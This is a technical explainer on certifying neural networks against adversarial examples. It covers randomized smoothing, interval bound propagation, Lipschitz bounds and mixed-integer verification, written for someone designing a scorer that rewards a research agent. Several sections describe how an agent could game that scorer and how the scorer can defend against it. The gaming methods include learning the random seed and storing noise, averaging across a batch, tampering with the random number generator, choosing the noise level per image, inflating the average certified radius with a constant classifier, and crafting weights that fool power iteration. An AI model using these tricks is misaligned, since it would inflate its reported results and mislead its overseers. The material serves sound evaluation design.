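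Smoothing is slow because it needs many samples. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each 32-by-32 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on one graphics card. A scorer with a fixed ε can often stop much earlier, because it only has to determine whether the certified radius is at least ε. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) does this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid however often they are checked. The scorer can therefore check the count during sampling and stop once the answer is clear.

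### Why spoiling gradients earns nothing

The theorem makes no assumption about f, which may be a large network of any design and may include rounding, random resizing or a thousand-step clean-up. The scorer only counts f's answers, so it doesn't matter whether f has useful gradients. The rounding step from the earlier example gains the agent hardly anything here, because noise with σ = 0.5 is much larger than a shift of a few brightness steps.

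The agent must make f classify noisy photographs correctly to raise its reward. This is ordinary supervised learning with noise added to the training data, and research agents can get quick, reliable feedback on it. Verifiers that analyse the network's weights may favour small or unusually simple networks, a problem that smoothing avoids. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) attributes smoothing's lead in certification to the same two properties, its scalability and its independence from architecture.

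### Denoising before classifying

f can be anything, including a pipeline. In denoised smoothing, one network removes the noise and a second, ordinary classifier labels the result. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues built such a pipeline entirely from models that others had already trained in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). Their denoiser was a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures.

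At each stage t, a diffusion model is trained to denoise a picture that has been multiplied by √a_t and mixed with noise of variance 1 − a_t. Carlini and colleagues therefore pick the stage where (1 − a_t)/a_t = σ², multiply the noisy photograph by √a_t and run the denoiser once. Image generators normally repeat this step hundreds of times, but a single pass gave better accuracy. The researchers think this is because each further step adds a little new noise and makes the denoiser fill in details that may be wrong. One pass also takes far less compute, which matters when each certificate requires 10,000 samples or more.

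On ImageNet, this method certified 71.1% of images at an l2 radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method, but the advantage disappeared at large radii. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined diffusion denoising with classifiers trained to handle noise, and raised the best certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%.

More recent work aims to adapt the pipeline to each photograph. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) guides the denoiser as it runs and accounts for the guidance in the certificate, which can improve both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) deals with the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images used to train the classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) varies the noise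 level by photograph, so that one system covers both small and large radii. The first two rows below use the best noise level for each radius, while the third uses the same system for every radius.

| ImageNet, certified accuracy at l2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
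| Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

For scale, a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet photograph by 8 brightness steps each.

An agent could assemble Carlini and colleagues' pipeline in an afternoon, since it takes about 15 lines of code beyond the two models. Rewarding this is fine because the certificates are true, though they apply to the smoothed classifier g.

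### False certificates by chance

Smoothing is sound only with high probability. If g is not robust on a photograph at radius ε, the scorer may still issue a false certificate, with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues show how to correct a test score for this. If the algorithm certifies a share Y/m of m photographs, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the share that is truly robust and correct is at least

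( 1/(1 − α) ) · ( Y/m − α − √( 2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m ) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ).

With α = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, this lowers a score of 45% on 1,000 photographs to 44.6%, a negligible correction for one honest run.

Repeated submissions make the gain from false certificates somewhat larger. Suppose g is not robust on 500 of the 1,000 photographs, and an agent submits the same network 150 times. Each run produces at most 0.5 false certificates on average, and the luckiest run might produce three, which would raise the score by 0.3 percentage points. The gain is much larger if the scorer keeps every certificate it has ever issued. Each of the 500 photographs then has up to 150 chances to receive a false certificate, and the probability that it receives at least one rises to as much as 1 − 0.999^150, or 14%. In the worst case, about 70 photographs would carry false certificates and the score would rise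 by 7 points. These are upper limits, since the probability of a false certificate in a single run is close to α only for photographs whose p_A lies right at the threshold.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing the rate takes many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. If the scorer divides α by 150,000, the chance of any false certificate in 150 submissions of 1,000 photographs is at most 0.1%. The cap falls only from 3.81σ to 3.56σ, and about 2.7 times as many samples would restore it. The photograph with 99,100 correct answers would keep a radius of about 1.15 instead of 1.16. A smoothing scorer should probably make this correction by default. The calculation ignores computer rounding errors, which can also produce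 false certificates.

### Control of the noise

All these guarantees require noise that is Gaussian, independent from one copy to the next, and unknown to the agent when it submits. The agent should therefore not choose the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random values. An agent that knows the seed could try thousands of small variations of f offline and submit the one that happens to score best on that noise. It could also store the noise vectors inside f, work out which one the scorer has added, subtract it and classify the clean photograph. Every answer would then agree, but the vote would not be evidence of how g behaves under fresh noise.

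f must also treat each noisy copy separately. Graphics cards process inputs in batches, and a submission could exploit this by averaging the batch. Averaging 1,000 noisy copies of one photograph reduces noise of σ = 0.5 to about 0.016 per value, or 4 brightness steps. An ordinary, fragile classifier can label that average correctly and return the same class for all 1,000 copies, so the scorer sees a unanimous vote. To prevent this, the scorer can mix copies of different photographs in each batch, or check that f's answer to a copy does not depend on the others. It should also reset f between calls, so that f cannot remember earlier answers.

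An agent with access to the scorer's software could alter the noise. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, modified the random number generator of a common numerical library by changing at most one bit in every 64. In one version, all the noise values were positive. They then certified 500 small photographs with 10,000 samples each. Among photographs where the prediction stayed the same, 18% received a radius more than twice the one computed with unmodified noise, and one received a radius 81 times as large. The largest ratios presumably come from photographs whose original radius was close to zero. For comparison, when Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at twice its certified radius, they succeeded on 53% of photographs. The standard test suite for random number generators from NIST, the US standards agency,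 did not detect Dahiya and colleagues' tampering.

#### A different noise level for each photograph

Choosing the noise level σ is a more ordinary way to cheat, and an agent could do it without noticing. Low noise preserves accuracy but limits the radius that can be certified, while high noise allows larger radii but obscures the photograph. In Sun, Mao and Vechev's tests of a diffusion pipeline on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, the pipeline certified 57.0% of photographs at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.25. With σ = 1.0, it certified 32.2% and 19.3% at those radii. The best σ differs a lot between photographs, so an agent can raise its score by trying several levels on each one and keeping the largest radius.

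The theorem compares the smoothed classifier g at x and at x + δ under the same σ, so it doesn't cover a rule that chooses σ separately for each photograph. If the rule picks σ = 1.0 for the original photograph and σ = 0.25 for the attacked one, a different smoothed classifier labels the attacked one, and the certificate doesn't apply to that classifier. Each additional noise level tried on a photograph also adds a chance of a false certificate.

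*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) found that, in the worst case, rules of this kind perform much worse as the number of input values grows. Sun, Mao and Vechev avoid the problem by proving that their rule picks the same σ throughout the ball. The rule is itself a smoothed classifier whose "classes" are noise levels, so it has its own certified radius, within which the choice of σ cannot change. The final radius is the smaller of the rule's radius and the classifier's, and the two failure probabilities add. With this method, certifying a photograph took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

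This effort seems unnecessary for a reward with a fixed ε. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the adaptive system certified 45.3%, compared with 57.0% for the plain pipeline with σ = 0.25. The adaptive system's advantage is reasonable performance at many radii at once. A scorer that fixes ε can require one σ for the entire submission and let the agent choose it.

### Deploying the wrong classifier

The certificate covers g, so the deployed system has to add noise and count answers for every photograph it classifies. Engineers have good reasons to skip this, because voting multiplies the computation and lowers accuracy. In Carlini and colleagues' pipeline, the ordinary classifier labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, while the smoothed version that certified 71.1% at radius 0.5 labels 82.8%. But the ordinary classifier has no certified protection, and modern undefended networks often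 have close to zero accuracy under attack at radius 0.5.

A deployed system can vote with far fewer noisy copies than the scorer uses. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds. Their procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which keeps the probability of returning a class other than g's to at most α. It abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise the abstention rate by moving a photograph almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the top class receives barely more than half of the votes. g would still classify the photograph correctly, but the deployed system would often give no answer. If abstentions are a problem, the scorer should require p_A to stay above one half by some margin throughout the certified ball, which makes the certified radius smaller.

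### The average certified radius

Smoothing returns a radius for each photograph, so a scorer could easily reward the average certified radius (ACR), counting the radius as zero for photographs that g gets wrong. Many researchers have used ACR to compare training methods. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) found ten papers at leading conferences that customized the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of them based the claim on ACR alone.

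Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR, however large. With K classes, some class makes up at least 1/K of the test photographs. A classifier that always returns this class has p_A = 1 on them, so the algorithm gives each a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). Therefore

ACR ≥ (1/K) · σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) ),

and this grows without limit as the number of samples n increases.

The caps grow slowly with n, as the table shows, but an agent that chooses σ can raise its score much faster. Noise does not affect a constant classifier's output, so the agent can make σ as large as it likes. With ten balanced classes and 100,000 samples, the classifier's ACR is 0.38σ. At σ = 3 that is 1.14, above the best CIFAR-10 result in Sun and colleagues' comparison, 0.844 at σ = 1.

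ACR gives much more weight to photographs that are already easy, so fixing σ and n does not solve the problem. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on two balanced classes with σ = 1. One always predicts the same class, and the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every photograph. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), the lower ACR with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher ACR again from 200 samples on.

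They then tested whether ignoring hard photographs is enough to reach a record ACR. They trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs for 60 or 70 of 150 rounds, then discarded every training photograph that it usually misclassified under noise. For the remaining rounds, they showed it the easy photographs more often and searched for noise that still made the network misclassify them. They discarded 20% of the training set at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0.

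| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | ACR | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on noisy photographs | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 23.7% |
| Best earlier method by ACR | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 38.5% |
| Training that discards hard photographs | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 38.9% |

The new method had the highest ACR at all three noise levels tested, although it abandoned part of the data. Its gain at large radii is real, as the last column shows. It did worse on hard photographs, and the earlier methods had the same bias. They all did worse than plain training on photographs where p_A is low. Their designers had not set out to abandon hard cases, so they seem to have drifted towards what the metric rewards. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments to raise ACR would probably drift the same way faster.

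Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at fixed radii, or the full distribution of p_A over the test set when the number of samples may vary. The first is the natural choice for a reward. If a single ε seems too crude, the scorer could cap each radius at some maximum and average the results. With ten balanced classes, a constant classifier could then earn at most a tenth of the maximum, whatever σ it uses. Capping also removes the incentive to raise p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on easy photographs that have already reached the maximum radius. Some incentive to favour easy photographs would remain below that maximum.

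### Why smoothing struggles with l-infinity

Gaussian smoothing certifies an l2 ball, while much of the work on adversarial examples uses the l-infinity ball. For an input with d values, the smallest l2 ball that contains an l-infinity ball of radius ε has radius ε√d, so the certified l-infinity radius is the certified l2 radius divided by √d.

For small photographs and ε = 8/255, this is the l2 radius of 1.74 from the earlier comparison of norms. The highest certified accuracy at radius 1.75 in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison is 23.1%. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388 and the required radius is 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples requires noise with σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white, which would leave hardly any photograph recognizable.

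Other kinds of noise might seem better suited to this ball, but three theoretical papers from 2020 largely rule that out.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise distribution that guarantees robustness at radius ε for every possible f, whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than a gap of γ. They prove that for at least 99% of the pixels, the variance of the noise must be at least of the order of

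d · ε² · (1 − γ)/γ².

The variance therefore grows in proportion to d, the number of input values. This is because f may be any classifier, including one that tries to detect whether an attacker has changed the photograph. The guarantee can hold for such an f only if the noise hides every allowed change almost completely. An l-infinity attacker can make changes of l2 length ε√d in many directions, so the noise has to be large in all of them. Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do.

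Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give an explicit limit for noise drawn independently, from the same symmetric and continuous distribution, for each value. If p_A is at least one half, the largest l-infinity radius that any such noise can certify satisfies

radius ≤ ( σ / (2√2 · √d) ) · ( 1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B ).

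With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the limit is about 16/255 for a 32-by-32 photograph and 2.3/255 for an ImageNet one. Gaussian noise achieves 5.4/255 and 0.8/255, so a better distribution could improve on it by at most a factor of three here.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar limit for any scheme that uses only how often the classifier f labels noisy copies of an input correctly. Such a scheme cannot certify useful accuracy at l-infinity radii much larger than order 1/√d.

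These results concern the worst possible f, and the problem is less severe for photographs. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. If each pixel becomes a block of four identical ones, averaging the block halves the noise, so σ can double. The l2 radius then doubles along with √d, so the l-infinity radius stays the same. In practice this has not been enough. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier was right on only 44% of photographs at σ = 1, which is less than a third of the noise needed for an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

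The limits apply because the scorer treats f as a black box, which is also why obfuscated gradients don't affect the score. Certifying robustness to l-infinity changes of 8/255 on large photographs would require more information about the network than its outputs on noisy inputs.

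## Interval and Lipschitz bounds

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, but a verifier can also use the network's weights. Interval bounds and Lipschitz bounds do this with the least computation. Neither needs random samples, so no false certificates arise by chance. However, they prove very little about most networks that weren't trained to be verified this way.

### Interval bound propagation

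Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every value the network computes with an interval that must contain it. It suits the l-infinity ball, which is already a set of intervals, one for each colour value. The verifier stores each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, each μ is a colour value in the photograph and each r is ε. The verifier then computes the intervals layer by layer.

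1. A layer of weighted sums computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. The signs don't affect the radius because an attacker can move each input in whichever direction does the damage.
2. A ReLU, the most common step between such layers, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. Its output never falls when its input rises, so the verifier applies it to both ends of the interval: [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].
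3. After the last layer, the verifier looks at the lower end of the margin's interval for each rival class. If all of these are above zero, it certifies the photograph.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, estimate that interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. They also build the subtraction of the two class scores into the last layer. This gives a tighter bound than subtracting the two scores' finished intervals, which would assume that the same image can give "cat" its lowest score and the rival class its highest.

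The interval is exact for a single layer of weighted sums. The earlier check of the rounding classifier was this calculation, because rounding is also a non-decreasing function and the verifier can apply it to both ends of the interval.

### A robust network that earns nothing

IBP can fail badly with just two layers. Suppose a network has one input x, and its margin for the correct class is

y = ReLU(x) − 0.5 · ReLU(2x) + 0.25.

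ReLU(2x) is always twice ReLU(x), so the first two terms cancel and y is 0.25 for every x. No attack can succeed. For the ball from −1 to 1, IBP starts with centre 0 and radius 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. The first layer computes x and 2x. Both centres are 0, and the radii are 1 and 2.
2. The ReLUs turn [−1, 1] into [0, 1] and [−2, 2] into [0, 2]. The centres are now 0.5 and 1, and so are the radii.
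3. The output layer has weights 1 and −0.5 and constant 0.25. Its centre is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, and its radius is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The interval for y runs from −0.75 to 1.25. Its lower end is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown" and the agent receives no reward, even though the network is robust.

For y to reach −0.75, ReLU(x) would have to be 0 while ReLU(2x) is 2, so x would have to be at most 0 and also equal to 1. IBP cannot rule this out because it computes a separate interval for each neuron and does not track that both neurons depend on the same x. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two inputs, where the true margin never falls below 0.3 but the interval bound is −0.6.

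The same thing happens wherever two paths through a network cancel. When both ReLUs in the example are active, the two layers together multiply x by 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. IBP adds the absolute values of the two terms instead, so it multiplies the radius by 1 + 1 = 2. Deep networks contain many such paths. Müller and colleagues found that most layers of weighted sums widen the average interval by a factor of 10 to 100. Even if the factor is 10 and each ReLU between layers halves the radius, an initial radius of 8/255 grows to almost 8 after three layers.

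An agent could tighten the interval in the example without changing the network's outputs. If it sets both first-layer weights to zero, y is still 0.25 everywhere, and the interval shrinks to the single value 0.25. The reward therefore depends on how a network computes its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves.

### Training on the bound

Certified training looks for weights with narrow intervals by putting the bound into the loss. For each training photograph, Gowal and colleagues compute the ordinary class scores and a set of worst-case scores, which combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all the others. With ℓ as the usual classification loss, they minimize

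κ · ℓ(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores).

Gradient descent can reduce the second term directly, because IBP uses the same kinds of operations as the network. Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0, where the intervals have no width and the loss is the ordinary one, and slowly raise ε to its target. They also lower κ from 1 to 0.5. In their tests, training needed the gradual increase in ε to work, presumably because an untrained network's intervals are too wide at the full radius to give a useful signal.

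Training with the IBP bound made the networks easier for IBP to certify. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP certified 31.6% of the images, and a nearly exact verifier with ten minutes per image certified 32.0%. The gap was wider at ε = 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the verifier certified 50.0%.

Training on IBP alone lowers ordinary accuracy considerably, so later methods combine the bound with an attack.

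- SABR, by Müller and colleagues, first runs PGD to find a damaging point in the ball. It then applies IBP to a small box around that point, with radius λε for some λ between 0 and 1, moving the box if necessary to keep it inside the ball. The researchers prove that when most ReLU inputs are negative, as in trained networks, the average interval after a ReLU grows more than in proportion to the box. A smaller box therefore removes a disproportionate share of the error.
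- MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, takes a weighted average of two losses, (1 − α) · ℓ(scores under attack) + α · ℓ(worst-case scores).

Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case, but this doesn't harm the reward, which depends only on the scorer's own verifier. De Palma and colleagues point out that less precise verifiers call for a larger α during training. An agent rewarded for IBP certificates would therefore push α towards 1 and lose more ordinary accuracy than one whose scorer uses a more precise verifier.

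### When tighter bounds train worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares five bounds for training and finds that IBP usually produces the best networks, even though it is the loosest of the common bounds. Tighter bounds, such as linear relaxations, keep some record of how each neuron depends on the input. The table shows the paper's results for one small network on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3. The paper measures tightness on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

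| Bound used for training and scoring | Tightness | Certified after training | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

With a perfect optimizer, this could not happen between IBP and hBox. hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies on the same network, so the best network for IBP would score at least as well under hBox. The problem must come from gradient descent, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons for it.

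The first problem is discontinuity, which means that a small change in a weight can make the bound jump. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where w is the weight to be trained. CROWN's lower bound is 1 when w is between −1 and 0, but it is w when w is between 0 and 1. If w is 0.1, the bound is 0.1, and following the gradient increases w. The bound then reaches 1 only when w reaches 1, although lowering w to just below 0 would also have given a bound of 1. The IBP bound is 1 for all w between −1 and 1.

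The other reason is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If training shifts all the first-layer weights along the gradient, the IBP bound changes piecewise linearly, while the CROWN and DeepZ bounds change as ratios of two polynomials. In a network with three linear layers and 100 neurons per layer, the degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 by Jovanović and colleagues' formula. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

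This explanation rests on only five bounds, and the researchers could not isolate each property because improving one often made another worse. None of their modified bounds beat IBP. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) provided better evidence in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens shallow local optima. On a small digit classifier at ε = 0.1, ordinary training gave 91.2% certified accuracy with IBP and 90.0% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically equivalent to CROWN. With averaging, IBP fell to 87.0% and DeepPoly rose to 91.5%. Ordinary IBP training still did best on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the tight bound required too much computation for the seven-layer network most of the field uses. The paradox thus seems to come largely from the optimizer,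 so an agent that found a better way to train might get better results with a tight bound than human researchers have.

#### What careful tuning changed

Some of the apparent progress since IBP came from tuning. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reimplemented the main methods in one library, fixed errors in how earlier code handled normalization layers, and tuned every method in the same way. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, IBP had failed to certify 8.2% more inputs, in relative terms, than the best newer method. After retuning, it failed to certify 2.5% more. The paradox also weakened. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that uses a tighter bound only for the last step, beat plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but lost to it at 8/255.

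In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used their own library, CTRAIN, to run 300 training trials for each method and benchmark, rather than comparing one network per method. They then plotted the best available combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all the methods performed about equally well, and the researchers conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. The older methods had previously performed worse partly because later work took a shortcut and dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss.

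A research agent can easily run 300 trials, so it would probably find such settings without help. It could also overfit, as human researchers do. Many papers in this field tuned their settings on the test set, and every method did worse when Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate photographs instead. A sealed test set guards against this. The agent could also save computation as Kaulen and colleagues did, by trying IBP first, using bounds that need more computation only for photographs IBP could not certify, and running a complete verifier only on the most promising networks.

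### Lipschitz certification

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, then

| margin(x) − margin(x′) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′. An attacker who moves the photograph by at most ε can therefore lower the margin by at most L · ε. The photograph is robust if, for every rival class,

margin(x) > L · ε.

This check usually measures distance in the l2 norm, though *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives a version for other norms.

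Finding the smallest valid L for a network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so verifiers multiply together one constant per layer instead. For a layer of weighted sums, the constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two inputs further apart, so its constant is 1. The scorer computes the product once per network, and each photograph then needs only one ordinary run and a comparison. In Murray (2026), *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, this takes milliseconds per input, and the tests include all 500,000 test inputs of a physics dataset.

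In the earlier example, the first layer has weights (1, 2) and spectral norm √5, and the second has weights (1, −0.5) and spectral norm √1.25. The product of the norms is 2.5, although y never changes, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0. With a margin of 0.25, the Lipschitz check certifies radii below 0.1 around x = 0, while IBP certifies radii below 0.25. The product is loose because it covers the worst case, where each layer's output lies in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Here the first layer's outputs, before the ReLU, all lie along (1, 2), which is at right angles to (1, −0.5), the direction that the second layer stretches most.

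An agent can't pass the check by multiplying all the scores by 10, because this multiplies L by 10 as well. But it can choose layers for which the product of spectral norms gives a tighter bound. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects every vector without changing its length, so its spectral norm is exactly 1. Many Lipschitz networks use such layers to fix L at 1, so training only has to produce large margins.

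The l2 check has the same √d problem with l-infinity balls as smoothing. Bounding the network's Lipschitz constant directly in the l-infinity norm avoids this. Each layer's constant is the largest row sum of |W|, which is also the largest factor by which IBP's maximum radius can grow in that layer. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that Lipschitz networks with special architectures do better than ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

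### Estimating the spectral norm from above

Computers can only approximate a spectral norm, and an estimate that is too low makes the certificate unsound. The common method, power iteration, starts with a vector v of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescales it to length 1. This gradually turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is the length of Wv. The spectral norm is the largest value this length can take, so the estimate is never too high, but it may be far too low if the scorer stops early.

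Gram iteration approaches from the other side. It replaces W by G₁ = WᵀW, then G₁ by G₂ = G₁ᵀG₁, and so on. Each round squares the spectral norm, so after k rounds it is the original norm raised to the power 2^k. The verifier then takes the Frobenius norm of G_k, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries and is never smaller than the spectral norm. Therefore

spectral norm of W ≤ ( Frobenius norm of G_k )^(1/2^k).

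For example, suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and the perpendicular direction by 1. Power iteration starts almost entirely in the second direction, with a component of 0.01 in the first.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.002 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.037 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.368 | 2.000 |
| 4 | 1.898 | 2.000 |

The true norm is 2, so a scorer that stopped power iteration after two rounds would certify almost twice the radius it can justify. Errors also multiply across layers. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 5% too low, the Lipschitz bound L is 40% too low. Gram iteration never underestimates the norm, so stopping it early only loses valid certificates. For a matrix with 512 columns, its estimate can be up to 10% too high after five rounds, and at most 0.3% too high after ten.

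The difference matters more when an agent chooses the weights. If the agent knows the starting vector, for instance because the submitted file contains it, it can choose weights so that this vector has no component in the direction the matrix stretches most. In exact arithmetic, power iteration would then never find that direction, however many rounds the scorer ran. Gram iteration has no starting vector to exploit. An earlier certifier ran it in exact fractions, which is very slow for large matrices. Murray runs it in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, tracks the rounding error and proves that the result is never below the true norm.

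### Lipschitz networks with a billion parameters

*LipNeXt*, from January 2026, reports that gains in earlier work on Lipschitz networks levelled off quickly as models grew. Its own design reaches more than a billion parameters, and its certified accuracy still improves with size. Murray cites billion-parameter models as the largest that Lipschitz certification has reached so far.

Two changes made this possible. *LipNeXt* trains its orthogonal matrices by moving from one orthogonal matrix to another, using a fast approximation, which removes the need for a separate constraint. It also replaces convolutions, the layers that usually combine neighbouring pixels, with a step that moves some of the values to neighbouring positions. This step doesn't lengthen a vector, so it doesn't increase L. A Lipschitz scorer can therefore handle large networks, provided that the agent builds them this way.

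### Networks that suit the bound

An agent rewarded for IBP certificates would learn to build networks with fewer paths that cancel and fewer ReLUs that switch on or off within the ball. Certified training already has this effect. Among Mao and colleagues' digit classifiers at ε = 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many switching ReLUs as an adversarially trained one. IBP training also tends to turn neurons off altogether, which narrows the intervals but leaves part of the network unused. With a Lipschitz reward, the agent would instead favour orthogonal layers and large margins.

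The certificates are true, so none of this is cheating. In principle it need not reduce accuracy either, because Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But training doesn't find such networks, and the ones it does find are less accurate on ordinary photographs. They may also be easy to verify only with the bound they were trained on, a problem that Gowal and colleagues noted in earlier work. A scorer can reduce the pressure to fit one bound, and remain sound, by running several sound verifiers on the same ball and certifying a photograph if any of them succeeds.

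Networks trained for verification score higher even under a much stronger verifier. De Palma compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture at ε = 2/255. The "teacher" was trained only on adversarial examples, and the "student" was trained to imitate it while keeping its own IBP bounds tight. The teacher withstood AutoAttack on 73.3% of the images and the student on 70.7%. On a sample of 500 images, a complete verifier given up to ten minutes per image certified 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. The teacher may well be more robust, but a certified reward would be over fifty times as high for the student.

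## Complete verifiers and the cost of running them

Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice, while the complete verifier in De Palma's comparison could spend ten minutes on a single image. The extra time lets a complete verifier settle cases that interval bounds leave open, such as the example network

y = ReLU(x) − 0.5 · ReLU(2x) + 0.25.

On [−1, 1], y is always 0.25, but its interval bound was −0.75. A complete verifier finds the exact minimum by considering two cases for each ReLU. Either the ReLU is on and outputs its input, or it is off and outputs zero.

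### A network as a mixed-integer program

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, which makes it much harder to solve. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which applies the method to networks for power systems, gives each ReLU a binary variable d that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose the ReLU's input a always lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Its output z then satisfies four inequalities:

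- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ a
- z ≤ u · d
- z ≤ a − l · (1 − d)

If d = 0, the first and third inequalities force z to be 0, and the second then requires a ≤ 0. If d = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal a, and the first requires a ≥ 0. Together, the four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, notes that this encoding replaces the long lists of either-or conditions in earlier ones. The network's weighted sums and the limits of an l-infinity ball are already linear, so the verifier can add them directly as constraints and minimize the margin.

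The example has two ReLUs and therefore four on-off combinations. If both are off, x is at most 0 and y = 0.25. If both are on, x is at least 0 and y = x − x + 0.25 = 0.25. In the other two combinations, one is on and the other is off, which is possible only at x = 0, where y is again 0.25. The minimum is 0.25, so the verifier certifies the network.

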